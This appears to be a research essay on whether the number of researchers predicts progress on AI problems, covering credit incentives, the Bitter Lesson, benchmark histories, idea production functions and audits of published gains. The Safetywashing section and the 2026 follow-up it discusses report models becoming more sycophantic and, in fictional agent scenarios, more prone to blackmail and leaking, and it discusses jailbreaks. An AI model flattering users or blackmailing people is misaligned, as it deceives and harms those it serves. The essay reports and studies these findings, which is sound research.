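Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community is often more likely to succeed if some of its members work on a method that looks second best. Scientists who want credit have a reason to choose a less popular method, because they would share the credit with fewer people.

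Suppose that 100 researchers can choose between two methods. Method A has a 60 percent chance of working if all 100 use it and a 56 percent chance if 70 do, because the last 30 people add little. Method B has a 24 percent chance if 30 people use it. If 70 researchers use A and 30 use B, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 67 percent, which is higher than if everyone uses A.

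Suppose that each method that works earns one prize, which is equally likely to go to anyone who used it. With everyone on A, each person has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize. If the first person to try B would have a 1 percent chance, switching improves that person's odds. Others follow, without any planning, until 70 are on A and 30 are on B, when everyone has the same 0.8 percent chance.

Science usually gives the credit to whoever makes a discovery first and little or nothing to anyone else. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained this priority rule as a way of allocating effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. The rule suits discoveries that society needs only once, because a second proof of the same theorem is worth much less than the first. Researchers in the weaker programme earn credit only if they finish first,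 so more researchers join the stronger programme than would if every success were rewarded. Some crowding into one approach is therefore efficient when that approach is clearly better.

Both arguments rely on credit going to the people who solve the problem, and on each newcomer reducing everyone else's chance of getting that credit. In machine learning, however, researchers earn much of their credit by publishing papers. A popular problem has a standard benchmark, reusable code and reviewers who already think it matters, so the thousandth researcher may be able to publish nearly as often as the hundredth. A researcher who can write three papers a year on the popular problem but only one on a neglected problem has little reason to switch, even when they would do the most good by switching.

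Credit also fails to spread people across methods when a new method needs many people before it can work. If method B had no chance of working with fewer than 20 people, the first person to switch would give up a 0.6 percent chance of the prize and gain nothing. All 100 would stay on A, although they would be better off if 30 of them moved together.

Researchers also have little career incentive to work outside their own field. The computational biologist luispedro wrote in *On Progress Studies* that a successful paper in another field would bring him few career benefits, because life sciences grant panels would not know what to make of it. His projects would often benefit from the help of computer scientists, but they would gain little in their own field by joining. A problem can therefore have many researchers and still lack people with the skills it requires.

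Funders and peer reviewers can also narrow the range of ideas a field pursues. Alzheimer's researchers have long disagreed about the roles of two proteins, amyloid and tau. The Scholarly Kitchen (2022), a blog about academic publishing, reported that some tau researchers had publicly complained that an amyloid "cabal" kept promising ideas about tau from getting funded. The writer did not know how true this was and noted that the field had become less divided.

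Lu and colleagues used a simulation to show how peer review could have this effect without collusion. They modelled 100 scientists, five of whom shared similar interests and submitted about ten times as many papers as the others. Some conferences now ask people who submit more papers to review more. When the simulation included a strong version of this rule, the accepted papers clustered more tightly around the interests of the five. The result depends on assuming that reviewers prefer work close to their own, and they present it as an illustration of what could happen, not a forecast.

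### Why some effort still matters

These objections don't imply that research is useless, only that a large number of researchers is weak evidence that a problem will be solved. Habryka thought it was good to get more smart people thinking about alignment, but he had doubts about going from a few hundred to 10,000 while nobody knew how to direct them.

Headcount is most informative when it is close to zero. If nobody is working on a problem, it will probably still be open in ten years, because a solution nearly always needs someone to look for it, test it and notice that it works. The main exception is a problem that goes away as a side effect of work on something else. A problem with 5,000 researchers, however, might be nearly solved, or they might be working on it because it has a benchmark that is easy to publish on.

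## The case that general progress in AI does the solving

Faults in AI systems sometimes disappear without a specialist fixing them, because the next generation of models is better at almost everything. If most faults disappear this way, the number of people working on a fault matters less than whether it shrinks as models get larger and train with more computing power.

The best-known version of this view is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power had far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of a particular problem. He attributed this to the falling cost of computing. Computing power is roughly fixed during a single research project, so researchers improve their systems by building in what they know. This helps at first and then levels off. A few years later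 computing is much cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes the specialized systems.

Many chess researchers tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Researchers had tried to make such systems work the way they thought their own minds worked, which Sutton called "a colossal waste of researcher's time".

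Adding specialists speeds up a solution much less when better general models are also reducing errors. Suppose, for illustration, that specialists cut a system's errors by 5 percent a year and better general models cut what remains by 30 percent a year. Errors would fall to a tenth of their original level in about 5.6 years. If twice as many specialists cut errors by 10 percent a year, it would take about 5.0 years. But if general models made no difference, doubling the specialists would reduce the wait from about 45 years to 22.

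Sutton's examples are all problems that were solved, so they cannot show how common such problems are. He also conceded that modern vision systems still use convolution, a design in which the network checks for the same pattern everywhere in an image. This design builds human knowledge about images into the network.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that uses pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right only half the time. Levesque also ruled out sentences that a program could resolve by checking which words often appear together. People score about 92 percent on the test.

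*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history that two of the test's creators helped write, describes years of slow progress. Specialists wrote rules, searched the web for background facts and built logical reasoning programs. Six systems entered a contest in 2016, and the best got 58 percent on a set of similar pronoun problems. In 2018 a rule-based program became the first to beat chance on the full standard set of 273 sentences, with 57.1 percent. Another program solved 84.2 percent of a slightly larger set when people prepared the sentences and background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software prepared them. The best neural network built and trained for the task reached 62.4 percent.

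Large language models, which nobody had designed to resolve pronouns, then raised the score from 72.5 percent in May 2019 to 90.1 percent that November.

Specialists still contributed to the result. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, got the 72.5 percent by fine-tuning BERT, a general language model from Google, on pronoun examples (training it further on them). The group that reached 90.1 percent had paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 similar problems. Only a year earlier, systems built on BERT had done no better than always giving the most common answer on a version of the test that asked whether one sentence follows from another. Kocijan's group found that the problems became much easier for the model when they were turned back into pronoun questions. So someone checking in 2018 whether general models were making progress would have wrongly concluded that they were not.

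Models solved the benchmark, but its creators do not think this amounted to common sense. Of the 273 sentences, 37 turned out to be solvable by word association. When other researchers tightened the scoring and removed hints from the data, the scores of fine-tuned models dropped significantly. Douglas Hofstadter had warned in 2011 that the challenge would attract "clever tricks" instead of work on understanding. These criticisms concern models from 2022 and earlier, and today's models are far more capable.

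The challenge is also a poor example of many researchers failing to solve a problem, because its only contest drew six entries. It shows that a general method can surpass the methods developed by a small group of specialists, and that a few specialists may be the ones who make it work.

### Learning from a few examples

*Few-shot learning* is the attempt to make machine learning systems learn from a handful of examples. They have typically needed thousands, whereas a child who has seen two giraffes can usually recognise a third. One specialist approach was *meta-learning*, in which a model practises on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

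In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in the model's input, followed by a new case to complete, without changing the parameters. At the time, the standard way to get a good score was to fine-tune a model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of each task.

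The same approach had produced poor results with GPT-2, an earlier model. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned system. GPT-3 scored 85 with a few examples and 81.5 with none. On TriviaQA, it scored 71.2 percent, which matched or beat every fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory. Brown and colleagues described their training method as a fairly straightforward enlargement of GPT-2's, with a bigger model, more varied data and longer training. They trained seven smaller versions as well, and the benefit of seeing examples tended to grow with model size.

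This is good evidence for Sutton's view, but "overtaken" needs some qualification. GPT-3 was more than five points behind the best fine-tuned system on CoQA. It also did badly on some benchmarks, including ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using questions people wrote to fool earlier models. The specialists' idea of meta-learning was also useful, even though scale replaced many of their methods. Brown and colleagues used it to explain what GPT-3 was doing, arguing that predicting varied text gives a model practice on many small tasks without anyone having to set them.

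### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, which is meant to make preparation useless.

A harder version of the test came out in March 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on it that May, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that describes it. In November 2026 the company's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to an ARC Prize Foundation result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Both are general models that people also use for writing and programming.

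Thousands of people had meanwhile been working on the test itself. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams sent 15,154 entries to the 2025 competition. The winner scored 24 percent at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by then, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 per puzzle. A year later, the competing teams had nearly caught up with the general models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent and the best reached 91.25 percent, with programs that run offline. The competition uses a separate set of hidden puzzles, so its scores are not exactly comparable with those of commercial models.

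Some of the general models' gains on ARC-AGI probably also came from work aimed at the test. Four leading AI companies reported their results on it when they released models in 2025, so they had a reason to care about the scores. Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 on grids of plain numbers, without mentioning colours or ARC. But the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the test's colour codes. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data. They could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had raised the score.

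Outside developers also built software around the models. One program had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers, which raised its score from 31 to 54 percent and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues described such programs as specific to one type of task, so the 23-point gain is better attributed to dedicated work than to general progress.

The third version of the test gives a partial check, because its format was new. It consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Leading models scored under 1 percent when it launched in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features.

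The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness, which is the software around the model. But OpenAI's features keep the model's earlier reasoning available and condense long histories. Both help with any long task, so they look more like general progress than training for the test. Even without them, the score rose by more than 60 points in half a year. Companies could still have trained on the public games, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise came from general progress.

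### How Safetywashing measured the link with capability

These histories each concern a single test. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined many safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* to find which ones improve simply because models become more capable. The title refers to presenting such improvements as progress on safety.

They first needed a single number for a model's general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then rescaled each benchmark's scores to have the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units.

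Next they applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, this sum captures what the scores have in common. In symbols, if *B* is the rescaled table and *w* is the list of weights, then

capability score of model *i* = (*B* × *w*)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the table. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

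Finally, Ren and colleagues tested the same models on a safety benchmark, reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. This is 100 percent if the models rank in the same order on both, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −100 percent if one ranking is the reverse of the other. They called anything under 40 percent low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. For image models, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

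| Area | Tests that rise with capability | Tests with a low or negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% | none |
| Ethics | ETHICS (moral knowledge) 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) −49.9%, sycophancy −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ Disambiguated 76.8%, Winogender 75.6% | Discrim-Eval 33.2%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, BBQ Ambiguous −37.3% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 81.2% | none |
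| Supervising abler AI | QuALITY 88.8%, GPQA 77.7% | none |
| Calibration, language | Brier score 95.5% | RMS calibration error 20.1% |
| Calibration, images | Brier score 98.5% | RMS calibration error 15.2% |
| Robustness, language | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5%, AdvGLUE++ 45.8% | Jailbreaks: GCG −28.4%, human-written −31.4%, TAP −42.8% |
| Robustness, images | ImageNet-A 97.9% | PGD attack −41.8% |
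| Dangerous knowledge | none | Chemical −81.1%, cyber −86.0%, biological −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. These benchmarks tracked training compute, the amount of calculation that went into a model, about as closely, with correlations of 83.1 percent for TruthfulQA and 91.6 percent for QuALITY. ANLI, on which GPT-3 had struggled, by then differed little from a test of general ability.

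More capable models are more robust on fixed tests, but not against deliberate attacks. They get more examples right on ANLI and ImageNet-A, two collections of difficult examples. But among image models that had all had special training against attacks, capability did not help against PGD attacks, in which software adjusts each image to exploit the particular model under test. Nor did capability help with *jailbreaks*, inputs written to make a chatbot ignore its safety training.

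For calibration, the result depends on the formula used to measure it. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, so it mixes calibration with accuracy. For example, on yes-or-no questions, a model that is always 50 percent confident and right half of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 99 percent confident and right 99 percent of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and about 0.01, where lower is better. The RMS calibration error leaves accuracy out and is zero for both. A graph of Brier scores could therefore appear to show calibration improving every year when only accuracy had improved.

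Some faults got worse with capability. More capable models were more sycophantic (they more often repeated the answer the user seemed to want). They also contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, which is almost unavoidable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point with GPT-5, which might count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it can produce a weapon design.

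Ren and colleagues concluded that if a safety test is sound and tracks capability, later models will probably do better on it anyway, so researchers may achieve more by working on faults that scale will not remove. They also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which faults those are, and recommended measuring each test's correlation with capability.

### What the correlations leave open

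A high correlation does not mean that a problem is close to being solved. If every model scored between 10 and 20 percent on a test, and the more capable ones always scored higher, the correlation would be 100 percent even though all the models failed.

A correlation between capability and safety also does not mean that dedicated work was useless, because that work may have helped produce the correlation. If every company adopts a new method against false statements in the same year that it doubles its computing power, newer models will be both more capable and more truthful, even if the method caused all of the improvement in truthfulness. Ren and colleagues compared finished models from different companies, so they could not separate the two causes. They recognised that a successful technique can itself create the link with scale, as when larger models become more robust than smaller ones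 only after a new training method is introduced.

The low correlations are less certain than the high ones. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 39 percent in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Of the three jailbreak correlations, only TAP's is that large, so the other two are weak evidence that capable models are easier to jailbreak, though they are better evidence that capability alone does not fix the problem.

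The closest follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), ran safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The tests were designed for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The paper measured capability by combining two tests of knowledge. This capability score had a correlation of 60 percent with success at ordinary customer service tasks, but only 8 percent with resisting jailbreaks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −44 percent, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios.

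These figures changed with the sample. With about 40 models, the correlation for jailbreaks rose to 34 percent and the one for blackmail and leaks shrank to −16 percent. Another test asked models to recognise harmless behaviour, and its correlation with one of the knowledge tests fell from 85 percent among the first nine models to 16 percent among 20. A few models are not enough to settle whether scaling fixes a fault. But general knowledge consistently predicted success at tasks better than it predicted safety.

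*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, mentions preliminary reports that more capable models can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that developers' choices also matter. After they adjusted for capability, the company that made a model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining differences in rank on blackmail and leaks, and for more than half on jailbreaks. Companies differ in many ways besides their safety work, and each contributed only a few models. Still, if general progress alone solved these problems, equally capable models should have been about equally safe.

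### General progress also takes researchers

Cheaper computing alone would not have produced the systems that support the case for scale. People invented the search methods, self-play training and neural networks in Sutton's examples, and the GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. So even if the number of specialists on a problem hardly matters, the number of people working on AI as a whole might matter a lot.

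Specialists also build the tests used to measure progress. Ernest Davis wrote most of the original Winograd sentences, at about three pairs an hour, and without them nobody could have tracked how quickly language models overtook the older programs.

If researchers took the advice of Ren and colleagues, they would move from problems that scale is already solving to problems that it is not. A large number of researchers on a problem would then be a sign that scale alone is unlikely to solve it.

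## Whether progress in whole fields rises with the number of researchers

If more researchers bring faster progress, a field that gains people should speed up, or at least keep its pace as its problems get harder. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, suggested testing this by measuring the scale and quality of human research effort and comparing it with past rates of progress in AI. Economists already had a formula for such comparisons, and several groups have since applied it to software.

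### The idea production function

The formula is called an *idea production function*, and it links research input to the growth of some measure of efficiency. For software, efficiency usually means how little computing a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A program that needs half as much computing for the same result is twice as efficient. The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual version in 1995:

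yearly growth rate of *A* = θ × *I*^λ / *A*^β

Here *A* is efficiency, *I* is research input (such as the number of researchers) and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra people add when some of them duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is 0, it makes no difference. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the tenth doubling of efficiency takes no more work than the first. The higher β is, the more work each new doubling takes.

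Suppose that 100 people make a face-recognition program 10 percent more efficient each year, and that λ is 0.5 and β is 1. With 200 people, efficiency would grow by about 14 percent a year instead of 20, because some of their work would overlap. Once the program was twice as efficient, 100 people would improve it by only 5 percent a year, because the easier ideas would have been used up. It would take 400 people to get back to 10 percent a year.

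Dividing λ by β gives *r*, the returns to research. When researchers and efficiency both grow steadily, efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of researchers. In the example *r* is 0.5, so the number of researchers has to double twice for efficiency to double once.

If researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), each doubling of total past effort eventually adds the same number of doublings of efficiency. This is a form of logarithmic returns, but the formula has no point at which the problem is solved, unlike Cotton-Barratt's model.

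### Computer chips and the wider economy

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated the number of researchers behind this growth by dividing research spending on chips by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, maintaining the same rate of doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the rate of progress had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, the number of transistors would have been doubling about every six weeks.

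Over those four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times and the number of researchers doubled about four times, so *r* was roughly 5. If the formula is right, progress would have slowed without the extra researchers.

It is harder to establish whether the formula is right. Bloom and colleagues also applied it to the productivity of the whole US economy, and Erdil and colleagues reanalysed those figures. The number of researchers and productivity had both risen so steadily since 1948 that their correlation was 0.974. Two steadily rising lines match closely whether or not one causes the other, so the 66 years of data contained about as much information as three independent years. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ was zero, in which case the growing number of researchers would have had no effect on productivity. They noted that other critics had found that the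 results depended on how one measures research, especially for Moore's law.

### Four kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated *r* for four kinds of software. They measured research input by counting the distinct researchers with papers on each subject in OpenAlex, and took growth rates for efficiency from earlier studies.

Computer vision is software that interprets images. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and is more efficient when the program needs less practice. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a nutritional standard.

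| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | *r* (median) | 90% range for *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

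The doubling times for authors follow from a simpler estimate in the same study, which divides growth in efficiency by growth in the number of authors.

In these four fields, the faster the number of authors grew, the faster efficiency grew. This is consistent with the headcount argument, but it could also happen if researchers moved into fields that were already progressing. Four fields are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

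The count for computer vision is especially doubtful because it includes only papers that OpenAlex had labelled as both computer vision and deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). The number of authors doubled every 13 months, which amounts to almost 600-fold growth in ten years. Many of these authors were probably vision researchers who had switched to deep learning, so a count of everyone in computer vision would have grown more slowly.

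The efficiency figures are also rough. Each field has a single figure, averaged over several years. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues assumed that software had doubled in efficiency every two years, as hardware had. They based this on a study which concluded that better software had helped at least as much as better hardware.

A single growth rate per field is not enough to estimate λ and β separately, and λ is the exponent that matters most for the headcount argument. For computer vision, the 90 percent range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0. Doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by about 20 percent at the bottom of that range and make it more than 60 times as fast at the top.

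Stockfish, a free chess program, has much better records. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its efficiency and estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and *r* at 0.83. With these values, doubling the research input speeds up progress by about 31 percent. They found statistically significant evidence that the input mattered (p = 0.004) but warned that a different model might overturn this result.

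However, the input was the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, a network of computers on which Stockfish's developers try out proposed changes. That number measures experiments, so it is weak evidence of how much an extra programmer would add. Efficiency jumped most in 2020, when the developers adopted a small neural network for judging positions. The technique came from programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so a count of Stockfish programmers would not have included its inventor.

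Simple division of growth rates can be misleading. For Stockfish, it gives an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The medians for the other four fields are all fairly close to what simple division gives, so they could be too high for the same reason.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) models the output of AI research as a function of the number of people in relevant computing jobs and the stock of computing power. In the model, the exponent is 0.8 for people and 0.2 for computing power, so doubling the number of people raises output by 74 percent and doubling computing power raises it by 15 percent.

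Even so, computing contributed more to growth because it increased so quickly. Computing power that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, enough to double output in this model, and papers and patents did double about every ten years. So an extra 1 percent of researchers can raise output more than an extra 1 percent of computing, even if cheaper computing accounts for most of the progress so far.

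Douglas and Verstyuk based these exponents on the share of research organisations' output that goes on pay, not on progress in AI. That share equals the exponent for labour if employers divide their spending efficiently. Their model fits papers and patents better than performance. An index combining thousands of machine learning benchmarks doubled about every two and a half to three years, much faster than the model predicts. They suspected that they had underestimated the computing used for AI, because AI's share of all computing had grown. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

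*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the computing used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The number of AI researchers has grown faster than total research effort, but any study that leaves out computing is likely to attribute some of its effects to researchers.

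Good estimates are so scarce that economists have borrowed the one from chess. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes a λ of about 0.4 from Stockfish and describes it as the return to human labour, although the figure came from computer tests. It then lowers the exponent to 0.14 because spending more does not buy proportionally more labour. At that value, doubling the budget for software research speeds up progress by about 10 percent.

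Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. It halved about every nine months, the same pace as the earlier estimate for computer vision. They could not say how much of this decline came from extra researchers. They listed among the biggest unknowns how fast efficiency is improving inside AI companies and how those companies divide their research budgets between people, data and computing. Their model also includes AI systems as a research input, which a count of human authors leaves out.

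### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked people who published in machine learning how much progress there would have been if only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI over the previous decade. The median answer, from 71 people, was 30 percent less. Ignoring any change in how hard ideas are to find, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.5, close to the Stockfish estimate.

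Respondents thought that other inputs mattered more. The median loss was 40 percent with half the funding or half the effort on training data, and 50 percent with half the progress in algorithms. It was also 50 percent if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. But the computing figure is not directly comparable with the one for people, because researchers would have only a quarter of the computing per dollar by the end of the decade, while the number of people would be halved.

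The researchers who ran the survey repeated the question in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported that respondents expected the largest loss from a smaller fall in computing costs and the smallest from halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms. In 2016, progress in algorithms had tied for the largest expected loss. Answers varied widely, and so many people chose 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question. Even those who understood it could only make informed guesses, because AI researchers have never seen their field with half as many people.

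### Attention in large fields

A larger field also produces more papers than its members can read. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) studied about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. When a subject published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received about 9 percent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17 percent when it published 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely to ever join it.

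Chu and Evans suggested that overloaded readers and reviewers fall back on work they already know, so a new idea has trouble gaining a following before newer ones arrive. If so, λ should fall as a field grows, because some of the extra work goes unread.

Citations measure attention, however, and a field might keep citing the same papers because they are right. Chu and Evans also found that papers in larger fields were less disruptive, but they used the same kind of citation measure that Holst and his co-authors have criticised. Benchmarks may make the problem less serious in machine learning, because people notice a method that beats all the others even if they have never heard of its inventor.

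### ImageNet and protein folding

The ImageNet competition ran from 2010 to 2017. Teams trained systems on about 1.2 million photographs to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, then tested them on new photographs. A system could make five guesses per photograph, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong.

The best error rate in the ImageNet image classification competition was 28 percent in 2010 and 26 percent in 2011. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network that got 15.3 percent, while the runner-up got 26.2 percent. Most competitors then switched to neural networks. The number of teams rose from 24 in 2013 to 36 in 2014, and the best error rate fell to 6.7 percent in 2014, 3.6 percent in 2015 and 2.3 percent in 2017. A person who had practised the task had an error rate of about 5 percent.

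The largest single improvement therefore came from a very small team, before most other researchers started working on the problem. Researchers then removed about 85 percent of the errors that AlexNet had left, with several different groups winning in turn. AlexNet depended on graphics chips that made training fast enough, decades of earlier work on neural networks, and the ImageNet photographs, which almost 50,000 online workers had helped to label.

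The gains also carried over to new photographs. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new test set by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that had done better on the old test still tended to do better on the new one. By the end of the competition, image classification was close to solved on the benchmark, but the drop in accuracy shows that it was not solved in use.

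Protein structure prediction has a longer history. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades biologists tried to work out the shape from the sequence. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested their methods every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can adjust a method to fit the answers. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and a prediction that scores around 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

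For years the winners typically scored around 40 or less on the hardest proteins. In 2018 the first version of AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, scored nearly 60. In 2020 the second version had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall, far ahead of about 100 other groups. The paper describing it has 34 authors.

AlphaFold relied on decades of other researchers' work, so it supports Habryka's view that a small, well-supported team can do more than a crowd less than it seems to. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over half a century and put in a public database. It also used the fact that parts of a protein that touch tend to mutate together, which specialists had been using to predict shapes for years. DeepMind had the engineers and computing power to get much more out of this material than anyone else had, but it could hardly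 have done so in 1994, when far fewer structures were available.

The scoring probably helped in both cases. It gave newcomers a way to prove themselves, and it showed everyone else when to abandon their own methods. But CASP had the same kind of scoring during its years of slow progress, so scoring alone was not enough to make progress fast. Neither history shows what would have happened with half as many competitors.

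### Audits of published progress

The progress on ImageNet held up on new photographs. In some other areas, much of the reported progress disappeared when researchers reran published methods under equal conditions.

Metric learning trains a network to judge similarity, for instance to place two photographs of the same species of bird close together and photographs of different species far apart. Papers often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that many of these papers had paired the new method with a stronger network than the old one had used, or had tuned it on the test set. When they gave every method the same network and tuned each with equal care on data separate from the test set, the improvement over the years was marginal at best.

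Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending items such as products and films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar tastes had liked, could often beat six of those seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not always beat a well-tuned linear model, an older and much simpler kind of model.

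It was hard to tell how much progress there had been in pruning, which makes a neural network smaller by deleting some of its connections. *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock et al., 2020) reviewed 81 papers, which used 195 different combinations of dataset and network. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. Pruning worked, but switching to a better network design usually helped more.

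Small advantages in tuning can add up to a lot of apparent progress. Suppose that 20 methods are equally good, and that researchers tune each new method carefully but run the previous one on its default settings. If tuning improves performance by 2 percent, every paper reports a 2 percent gain. Someone who multiplied the gains would conclude that performance had risen by almost half, although it had not risen at all.

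In such a field, the number of authors and the amount of reported progress can grow together for years. A study that measured output by published gains would then find good returns to research, even though the real λ could be close to zero.

These audits do not show that most published progress in machine learning is illusory. The auditors chose areas they had reason to suspect, and image recognition was improving rapidly in the same years. But DomainBed, a comparison of methods for handling distribution shift, found a similar pattern in a fourth area.

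### From a field to a single problem

Related problems can progress at very different rates even when many of the same people work on them. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch et al., 2022) found that better algorithms had made linear programming about nine times faster in 20 years. They had made mixed-integer programming, in which some quantities must be whole numbers (such as the number of lorries a company sends out), about 50 times faster. Many of the same companies and researchers build software for both. Koch and colleagues added that these averages hid a lot of variation, because new programs could solve some problems in seconds that old ones could not solve in any reasonable time.

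Efficiency also measures only the compute needed to reach a level of performance that some system has already reached, so a gain in efficiency doesn't show that a problem has been solved. The compute needed to train an image classifier could halve every nine months while classifiers still misread a stop sign with stickers on it.

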